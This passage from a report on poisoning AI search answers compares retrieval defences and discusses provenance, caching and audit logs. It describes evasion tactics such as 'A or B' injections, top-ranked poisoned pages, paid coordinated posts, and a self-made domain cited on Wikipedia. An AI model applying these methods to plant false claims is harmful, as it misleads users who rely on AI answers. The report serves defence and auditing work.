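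This works well in the filter example. Page E contradicts A, B and C, while D contradicts nobody, so the largest group is A, B, C and D. The tool would then answer "six months" and could still report the recall. In their experiments, though, Shen and colleagues removed every page from which the model answered "I don't know" before comparing the rest. If the model had only been asked about the interval, that step would discard page D. An operator who wants to keep such warnings would have to skip that step.

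Giving the model whole pages instead of keywords helps with long answers. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, out of 100, for biographies based on ten pages, with a prompt injection on either the first or the last page.

| Model and method | No attack | Injection on first page | Injection on last page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no defence | 72.6 | 65.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RobustRAG | 56.0 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
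| Llama 3.2 3B, ReliabilityRAG | 73.0 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG protected the biographies but made them considerably worse even when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG barely reduced their quality. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages that make false claims.

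The extra time is modest. With Mistral-7B, a typical question took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17 for ten pages, and 1.32 instead of 0.25 for 50. In its developers' tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as a system without a defence.

When there are 50 pages, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples that favour highly ranked pages and compare the answers from those samples, so the method depends on the search engine's ranking. A malicious page got into the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it was ranked last, 12.3% when it was in the middle, and 61.4% when it was at the top. Someone who gets a poisoned page to the top of the results has therefore overcome much of this defence.

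An attacker can also avoid a contradiction by offering both answers. The researchers tested injections that made the model answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. This answer is rarely classified as contradicting "A", and the share of top-ranked malicious pages that were selected rose to 72.4%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose A when it wrote the final answer. In the filter case, page E might recommend "every six to 24 months", which would be harder to catch but also less likely to make the tool answer 24 months.

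If two groups of pages are the same size, the method uses the ranking to choose between them. For example, if the tool had retrieved only pages A, D and E, the group containing A and D would be the same size as the group containing D and E, and the tool would answer 24 months if E ranked above A.

### Other ways to find the odd page

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pages without generating an answer from each. It passes the question through a separate small model, once alone and once with each page, and records how each page changes the model's internal values. It then subtracts what the changes have in common and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the pages. A minority of pages can't move this point very far. The system drops the pages far from it and keeps at most half of all the pages, rounded up.

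Across three small models and three question sets, with one false page among ten, the attacker's answer appeared for 32–61% of questions without a defence, 3–34% with RobustRAG and 3–11% with RAGSentinel. On NQ, RAGSentinel took 0.99 seconds per question, compared with 3.15 for RobustRAG and 0.49 with no defence. RAGSentinel sometimes made answers worse when there was no attack. On MS MARCO, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86% to 72%, while Mistral-7B's stayed at 82%.

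Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal values that an attacker cannot erase by rewording the page. But their method measures distance from the majority, so it could mistake a true claim for a false one when the majority is wrong. Their proof assumes that fewer than half the pages are poisoned and that the honest pages lie close together. In the filter example, RAGSentinel would keep at most three of the five pages, probably A, B and C. It would remove page E, but also page D, which is about something else.

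Other systems bring in evidence from outside the first set of pages. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes Astute RAG and TrustRAG as comparing the pages with what the model learned in training. This could help with the filter interval but not with a recall more recent than the training data. *ShieldRAG* runs a second round of searches using the candidate answers from the first. For the filter, it might run one search for pages about changing a cartridge every six months and another for pages about changing it every 24 months. The second round can find honest pages that the first missed, or more pages by whoever wrote page E.

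### Independent agreement

So far, each page has counted as separate evidence. Agreement among pages is independent if they contain the same claim but didn't get it from one another or from the same author. If the agreement isn't independent, the number of pages that agree can be very misleading.

Suppose a page is right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no claim. The page is then nine times as likely to contain the claim if it is true as if it is false, so finding the claim there multiplies the odds that it is true by nine. Three independent pages multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Three copies of one page multiply them only by nine, because the second and third would match the first whether or not the claim was true. Starting from even odds, the claim is 99.9% likely to be true if the pages are independent and 90% likely if they are copies.

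Even a small chance of copying makes a large difference. If there is a 20% chance that the three pages share one origin, the probability that all three state the claim is

- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.763 if the claim is true
- 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.021 if it is false

The odds then rise by a factor of about 37, not 729. An auditor would learn more by ruling out a common origin than by finding a fourth page that agrees.

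In the filter case, suppose the interval must be either six or 24 months, and that each page, including E, is right 90% of the time. If A, B and C are independent, the evidence favours six months by 729 to nine, or 81 to one. If B and C copied A, the evidence is tied at nine to nine. Honest pages may well share a source too. All three could have taken the figure from the manufacturer's manual, in which case they would count as a single source, though a very reliable one.

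The same caution applies to asking several models. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that agents that share a corrupted context can amplify the poison together. If five agents have all read page E and answer "24 months", their answers provide little more evidence than one agent's answer would.

### Thirteen posts for $14

Someone can create the appearance of agreement for very little money. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 for 13 posts about an invented imaging method, spread over five websites: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. The firm used existing accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. A person who saw Doubao's answer and searched for confirmation could have found the same method on four other sites, even though a single customer had paid for all the posts.

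Counting websites instead of pages would have reduced the number of apparently independent sources from 13 to five, but there was actually only one. As with the invented concept, no legitimate pages competed with these posts.

If page E's author bought 13 such posts, the posts would outnumber pages A, B and C. An auditor who treated all 16 pages as independent would calculate odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of 24 months. Counting the 13 posts as one source would restore the odds of 81 to one in favour of six months. If the tool retrieved the 13 posts, RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel would all be vulnerable to them, because each method follows the larger group.

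### The rabies hoax

In June 2026, a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies appeared in Search Assist, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) links the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that tries to get misinformation into AI models. One of the posts, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), said Vice President JD Vance had infected Trump with a bite meant to give him superpowers. Few people would have taken it seriously, and Reddit told AdNews it had not acted against the group because its content was clearly satire.

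A website called WKNA49 then presented the story as news. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the DuckDuckGo answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. WKNA49 had repeated a Reddit story and ABC News had not reported it, but to a reader the citations looked like confirmation from two news organisations. A support check would have rejected the ABC link but passed the one to WKNA49. Only tracing the article back to Reddit would show that the posts and the article were one source.

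The lack of other reports should also have counted against the claim in this case. Every major news organisation would report the death of a president, so the absence of coverage was overwhelming evidence that the claim was false. If three maintenance guides don't mention a filter recall, that is much weaker evidence against the recall.

The hoax pages may not have caused all of the error. Dellinger blames both the coordinated campaign and how poorly the AI combined its sources. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked."

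### Detecting a common origin

Liu and colleagues suggest signs that posts belong to one campaign: nearly identical text on different sites, posts published close together, and accounts that abruptly change subject. An auditor can also look for unusual details that pages share. Each of these checks can miss copies and flag honest pages.

| Sign | Copies it can miss | Honest pages it can flag |
|---|---|---|
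| Nearly identical wording | Copies that a language model has rewritten | Newspapers that print the same recall notice |
| Publication within minutes | Posts spread over several weeks | News sites that report a recall on the day |
| Account suddenly changes subject | Accounts that always cover the subject | Writers who cover many subjects |
| Same unusual detail or error | Copies with that detail changed | Pages that share a common misconception |

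Newspapers that print the same recall notice share an origin, so an auditor should count them as one source for the recall. The auditor should not treat them as part of a campaign.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose each page is wrong 10% of the time, and its error is equally likely to be any of ten values. Two independent pages give the same wrong value 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, while a page and its copy do so 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often. They give the same correct value 81% of the time if they are independent and 90% if one is a copy, so the fact that A, B and C all give six months is almost no evidence that they copied one another. It would be much stronger evidence if two of them also gave the same wrong model number for the cartridge.

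The $14 campaign shows the signs that Liu and colleagues list, but they drew those signs partly from that campaign, so the match does not test the list. They say that the detection and false-alarm rates in practice are unknown, and that a single page should not be labelled as paid promotion without outside evidence.

Either mistake could change the verdict on the filter. If the auditor misses that 13 posts are copies of page E, 24 months becomes the most common figure. If the auditor wrongly decides that A, B and C are copies, six months no longer leads and page E no longer stands out. As a precaution, the auditor can calculate the odds twice, once treating the suspected pages as copies and once treating them as independent. If the verdict changes, the auditor needs to find out where the pages got their figure, perhaps by checking their publication dates or owners, before accusing anyone.

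## Where a page came from, and what the model read

Provenance is the record of who published a page, when, and how it has changed. An auditor who suspects that several pages share an author can use it to find out who is behind them. But the auditor could investigate the wrong text, because the page they open may differ from what the model read. The author may have changed the page since, or the tool may have used an old copy or read only part of it.

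### Finding out who is behind a page

Every web address contains a domain, such as example.com, that someone has to register. Public records usually show the registration date even when they hide the owner's name. A new domain is a reason for some doubt, since a poisoner may need a new website. Suppose one page in 1,000 is poisoned, and half of poisoned pages and 5% of honest ones are on domains less than a year old. A young domain then raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to about 1%, and an older one lowers it to about 0.05%. Page E's author could avoid this check by buying an old domain or posting the guide on someone else's website.

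The auditor can then check whether the publisher exists outside its own website. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states that publishes articles about local races to influence AI chatbots. Local newspapers are easy to imitate because few people outside an area know its newspapers. The auditor could look for the named reporters' work elsewhere, a matching company registration, or signs that "local" sites in different states have the same owner. A genuine one-person blog might also fail most of these tests.

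An edit history can show when a claim appeared. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and records which account made each change. Most other websites publish no history, so the auditor depends on archives such as the Wayback Machine, which save copies of pages at irregular intervals. If a copy of page E from last year gives six months, someone has changed the figure since. The change might be the poisoning, or the publisher might have updated the guide for a new model of filter.

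References can show where a claim started. The auditor follows each one back until it reaches someone with first-hand knowledge, such as the manufacturer, or there are no more references to follow. If page E cites another guide that cites page E, the two citations add no evidence for the claim.

All these checks examine the page's background, while comparing the claim with an official source tests the claim itself. For the filter interval, that source is the manufacturer's manual, which gives six months. The manufacturer may have its own interests, though, because it sells more cartridges if people change them often.

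### The invented championship

In a blog post from 2026, Ron Stoner describes how he became world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real German card game from 1994, without playing in a championship. As far as he knows, there has never been one. He did it in three steps:

1. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12.
2. He published a press release there, written by a language model, announcing that he had beaten players from more than twenty countries in Munich in January 2025.
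3. He added a paragraph about his victory to the game's Wikipedia article, with the press release as its only reference.

This took about twenty minutes. When he asked several leading language models who the champion was, they named him. He does not report how many times he asked or how often the models gave another answer, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how reliably. It was also an easy case, because no genuine page named a different champion.

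Clicking the reference in the Wikipedia article shows that the article relies on 6nimmt.com, which has no supporting source. The two pages are therefore one source, even though they seem to confirm each other. An auditor who counted them separately would make the same mistake as one who counted copies of page E separately.

A single source can still be right. The organiser of a small but genuine tournament might be the only person to write about it, and might well add the result to Wikipedia. To show that the supposed world championship did not happen, the auditor needs to consider who else would have reported it. The game's publisher would almost certainly have mentioned it, and some of the players from twenty countries would probably have posted about it. As with the rabies hoax, their silence is strong evidence against the claim.

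Stoner suggests another clue, a recent Wikipedia edit whose only outside reference is to a domain registered at about the same time. Software can easily find this pattern, though the organisers of a new tournament could produce it honestly. The false paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until minutes after Stoner published his post. By then, a rule that flags only new websites and edits might have missed both, but comparing the two dates with each other would have revealed the pattern at any time.

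### False support numbers

Checking against an official source is most useful when a poisoned claim appears on a reputable website. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz into fake customer-service numbers in the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers found active campaigns against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts with fake numbers appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites. Gizmodo had also covered a report by the security company Aurascape on planted numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

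A false Lufthansa number on a university's website would pass checks of the publisher and the domain's age, because the university is real and has owned the domain for years. It would also pass a search for other pages that agree, since the same number may appear in many posts. Calling the number also proves little, because according to Globes, the people who answer sound professional and offer to help with genuine tasks, but charge far more than the official rates.

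The reader can settle whether a number is Lufthansa's by checking the airline's own website, because the airline decides which numbers it uses. The reader has to reach that website without the AI tool, for example by typing the address printed on a ticket, because asking the tool for the official site could lead back to the same people. The posts put emojis and unusual characters into the numbers, so a reviewer using software should compare only the digits.

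An official source can show that every customer care number in an AI answer is false. The Indian food delivery company Swiggy states on its website: "We do not have any official customer care phone lines." Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode explained that Swiggy mainly resolves problems in its app, but also listed phone numbers. A reviewer who only looked for a matching number on Swiggy's site might conclude that the page was incomplete and miss the statement that rules the numbers out.

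When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI answers fell outside its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. Globes says the researchers had supplied documented evidence of active scams. Repeated queries normally produce different answers, so failing to reproduce an answer is poor evidence that it never occurred. A record of what the model read for the original answer would have been a better basis for the decision.

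### One comment on a trusted forum

If someone had posted the sentence recommending Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant, as a Reddit comment, the provenance checks would have produced very different results from those for the championship.

| Check | Invented championship | False support number on a university website | Comment about Sol Azteca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age | Suspicious while the website is new | Passes | Passes |
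| Publisher | No known organiser | Passes | Passes |
| Edit history | Shows a single edit adding the claim and its reference | Often not public | Shows the comment's date and account |
| References | Lead to one website with no source | Do not lead to the company | None to follow |
| Official source | The game's publisher does not mention the event | The company gives another number, or none | A register of licensed restaurants does not list it |

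The domain and publisher checks pass because they assess Reddit rather than the person who wrote the comment. On any site where the public can post, the auditor has to check the account that posted the comment. A research agent may not be able to do this, because a search snippet of about 25 words leaves little room for an author's name, a date or the replies.

An account's age is weak evidence of whether a post was planted. The firm that planted 13 posts for $14 used existing accounts, and an honest poster may have a new one. Suppose page D were a forum comment by someone who had found a faulty cartridge from batch 7 and joined only to warn other owners. The account would have no history and its only post would name a product, so it would look much like a planted advertisement. The auditor could check the warning against a recall register, which would not list a recall that a poisoner had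 made up.

An official source can settle only part of a question of opinion. A register could show that Sol Azteca does not exist. But if the comment had praised a real, mediocre restaurant, the recommendation could not be proved false that way, and the account's history might be the only evidence that the restaurant had paid for it.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a page so that others can check its origin. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Changing one character, such as a digit in "24 months", produces a different hash. The software then uses a secret key to create a signature for that hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

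A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact text. The auditor needs other evidence, usually a certificate, to connect the key to a particular company. The auditor also needs someone other than the signer to confirm the date, since a signer can put any date on a document.

A signature lets the reader trust a text as much as the signer deserves to be trusted, but it doesn't prove that the text is true. Page E's author can sign the sentence "Change the cartridge every 24 months", and the signature will be valid. The manufacturer's signature on a page that gives six months is more useful, but only because the manufacturer knows the product.

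Content Credentials use the same idea for media files. They are signed records that can include which camera or program made a photo, video or recording and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard. If page E included a photo of a clean-looking cartridge, its credentials might prove that a camera took the picture and nobody altered it afterwards, but they would not show that the cartridge was 24 months old. A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, because most files have never had one and many websites remove them from uploaded files.

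Signatures are also hard to carry through to a search answer. The tool strips a page down to text and may summarise it, so the hash of the result no longer matches the one the publisher signed. A reviewer could verify the signature on the original page, but would still need to establish what the model received.

### Stored copies

The page a reader sees in a browser may be newer than the version the AI service used for its answer. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* between September and November 2026. They set up two websites and put unguessable codes on each page. They asked AI services to read a page and report a code, changed the page, and asked again. The websites' logs showed whether the service had fetched the page a second time.

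Every 45 minutes for about three days, they also asked the services for public numbers that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain. An old number in an answer shows how old the service's copy of the page is.

| Service, through its API | After the researchers changed a page | Typical delay for rising numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Old version for about 30 minutes, and sometimes longer | About 1 hour |
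| xAI | Old version for a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | Old version for a day or more | About 11 hours |
| Google | Fetched the page again for each question | Almost none |

OpenAI's entry is "sometimes longer" because about 60% of its answers still gave the old version after it had fetched the new one. The researchers don't know why. A website's log is therefore not enough to establish what the model read, since a recent visit from a tool doesn't show that the tool used the recent text.

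Websites can tell browsers and other software how long to keep a copy of a page, but the services largely ignored these instructions. The main exception was Anthropic, which from mid-October fetched the researchers' own pages again if they carried an instruction not to store them. In a test on 90 busy public homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers used a copy more than an hour old, and 7% used one more than a week old.

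OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another. Chen and colleagues showed this by asking for a different code each time, so that the service could not repeat an earlier answer. The ChatGPT and Claude apps shared pages between separate accounts in all three tests, Grok did so in two of three, and the Gemini app did not.

Sharing can prolong the effect of a brief change. Suppose a tool like this retrieves page E for one user in the morning, and another user asks about the filter in the afternoon.

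| Time | Page E on the web | Copy held by the tool | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 24 months | 24 months | First user asks, and the tool fetches the page |
| 9:10 | Six months | 24 months | Author changes the page |
| 14:00 | Six months | 24 months | Second user gets "24 months [E]" |
| 14:05 | Six months | 24 months | Second user opens the link |

The model reported its copy of page E accurately, but the page stayed online in its poisoned form for only ten minutes after the tool fetched it. The second user therefore finds a page that contradicts the answer. The citation fails a support check, and it is natural to conclude, wrongly, that the model misread the page or invented the figure. The same thing can happen when moderators of an honest forum promptly delete a false comment. Globes reports a similar problem with the fake support numbers, which AI tools continue to get from archived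 copies after a website removes the post. Those archives can at least help a reviewer find the deleted text.

A stored error can keep a legitimate page out of answers. In a test that lasted up to about 11 hours, Anthropic's service did not refetch a page that had returned an error, even after the page was working again. If page D had been briefly unavailable when the tool first tried to read it, answers could have omitted the recall for the rest of the day, even with no poisoned page involved.

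These tests gave each service a web address to read. A search tool may instead work from the snippets in its search results, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in more than half of its searches. The tests did not measure how old those snippets are. Both test websites were new, and services may treat established ones differently.

### Text the model did not read

A tool may also use less of a page than the reader sees. The three services that Chen and colleagues tested in full (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) did not read text that a page adds with JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. They also ignored text inside script blocks, including the structured descriptions that about 40% of the popular homepages in the study provide for software to read.

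The model can miss accurate evidence if the tool that retrieves pages doesn't run JavaScript. If the manufacturer's website uses JavaScript to add a banner about the recall, the tool will miss a warning that visitors see. On a forum that loads replies as the reader scrolls, the tool may retrieve a poisoned comment without the replies that correct it. A reviewer who opened the thread would find those replies and could wrongly assume that the model had received them too.

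Length and file type also affect what the model reads. xAI's service downloaded the whole page but read only the first half megabyte, and it did not tell the user. The median public homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes, so most pages would fit, but a correction near the end of a very long thread might be cut off. OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them. This depended on how the website labelled the file, since the service read the same text when the website labelled it as plain text or an ordinary web page.

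A site can also serve different text to AI fetchers than it serves to human visitors.

In all these cases, a reviewer who checks whether a claim is on the page today still can't tell whether the model read it there or invented it.

### What the log has to contain

To investigate an answer later, an auditor needs a log with at least the following items.

| Item | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
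| Search query | Why the tool found the page |
| Times of the fetch and the answer | Which version of the page the tool could have read |
| Full address | Whose page it was |
| Exact text given to the model | Whether the page contained the claim, and whether removing it changes the answer |
| Hash of that text | Whether anyone has changed the stored text since |

The text has to be what entered the context, after any trimming or summarising. A copy of the full web page would show that page E contained "24 months", but not whether that phrase reached the model. Both times are needed because a tool can fetch a page in the morning and use it in the afternoon, as in the filter timeline.

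A hash protects the log only if the person who might alter the text can't also replace the hash. An operator that wanted to hide a mistake could edit the stored text and calculate a new hash. To avoid being suspected of this, it could regularly send its hashes to an outside organisation, which would learn nothing about users' questions from them.

Storage should be manageable. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question in the home-internet study, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation gives 10 kilobytes as the size of an average web page. At those figures, storing all the text for a billion answers would take about 260 terabytes. Because many answers use the same stored copy, the operator could keep each distinct text once and record only its 32-byte hash with each answer. The hashes for a billion answers would take less than one terabyte, plus the space for the texts. The queries may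 be more of a problem than the space, since they can reveal illnesses, debts and political views. An operator would need to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

A reader can make a weaker version of this record by immediately saving the answer, the time and a copy of every linked page. Asking a public archive to save the pages is better, because the date then comes from someone other than the person complaining. Saved copies would not prove what the model read, but they would make it harder for whoever wrote page E to remove the evidence.

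### Signed entries in a closed collection

Keeping such records is easier when an organisation chooses what its AI system can search, as with a company help desk that answers from a fixed set of guides. *RAGtrap*, by Kapelinski and Kreutz, presents a system that signs an entry for every passage as it joins the collection. The entry contains the passage's address, who supplied it, its hash, the time, and the results of any screening for poison.

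The system can search these entries in two ways after an incident:

- Given a suspicious passage, it calculates the hash and looks up who supplied that text.
- Given a supplier known to be compromised, it lists and deletes everything that supplier contributed.

Suppose page E is one passage in a shared maintenance document, alongside passages from honest contributors. Deleting the whole document would also remove their good advice. RAGtrap deletes only the passages from page E's supplier, and in its developers' tests it removed no passages from other sources. Looking up the supplier takes no calls to a language model, whereas RAGForensics and RAGOrigin use a model to judge or score the suspect texts. However, RAGtrap requires the organisation to have recorded everything in advance.

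The system cannot detect that page E is poisoned. As Kapelinski and Kreutz put it, the signature certifies where a passage came from, not that it is safe. Someone has to find the suspicious passage separately, perhaps by measuring its influence on the wrong answer.

The lookup also relies on exact hashes, so if the investigator copies the passage from a report that added a single comma, the hash will not match and the system will return no name. The researchers therefore recommend logging an identifier for each passage behind an answer, so that investigators can retrieve the original text. The system also returns no name if two suppliers contributed identical text. This is sensible because page E's author could otherwise copy an honest page word for word to throw suspicion on its publisher.

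How much the organisation deletes from a forum depends on how it defines a supplier. If Reddit counts as one supplier, the comment about Sol Azteca could lead the organisation to delete every Reddit passage in the collection. If each account counts as a supplier, it can delete one person's comments and keep the rest of the thread.

An AI search tool could make similar entries each time it stores a copy of a web page, but it would often know only the page's domain, not its author. The design also assumes an honest operator, because the operator holds the signing key. This assumption is reasonable when a company is repairing its own help desk, but less so when an outside reviewer is investigating the company.

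### What outsiders can see

No AI search company in these tests showed ordinary users how old the text behind an answer was. Developers get more information, depending on the company and the tool.

OpenAI gives developers a list of the addresses the model consulted and a record of each page the model opened or searched within. Each citation includes its position in the answer, so a reviewer can tell which sentence it belongs to. The documentation describes no way to get a page's text or the time it was fetched. Developers who use the older Chat Completions interface do not get the complete list of sources.

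The OpenAI tool has a setting that restricts it to stored and indexed pages. If a reviewer gets "24 months" with this setting and "six months" with live access, one possible explanation is that the stored copy is out of date. The reviewer would have to repeat both tests several times, because answers vary even under the same setting and live access can also return a stored copy for half an hour.

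Anthropic's tool for fetching a given page returns much more than its search tool does. It returns the full text, unencrypted, and the time of retrieval. If the developer turns on citations, it also returns the quoted passage and its position on the page. In the filter case, a reviewer could give the tool page E's address and check whether the text contains "24 months" and whether the copy is recent. This would show only what the tool retrieves now, which may differ from what it retrieved for the original user.

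The model may also have used only part of the returned text. In newer versions of the fetch tool, as in the search tool, the model can filter the page first. To make the returned text match what the model used, a reviewer can use the older version, which does not filter, as long as no length limit cuts the page short.

Google's API returned no fetch times in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and it also doesn't give a full list of what the model read. Perplexity's API may give a reviewer even less, since nearly all its answers in the home-internet study lacked citations.

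None of this lets an outsider see the log of someone else's conversation. Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, but it is limited to vetted researchers studying systemic risks.

Researchers might use this access to study a network of fake local newspapers during a European election. With retrieval logs for a large sample of political questions, they could count how often the network's pages reached the model and compare the resulting answers with answers generated without those pages. If they had only the published answers and links, they would miss every page the model used but did not cite. Their request would have to fit the law's purpose and protect users' privacy, and the company could provide the text the model read only if it had kept it.
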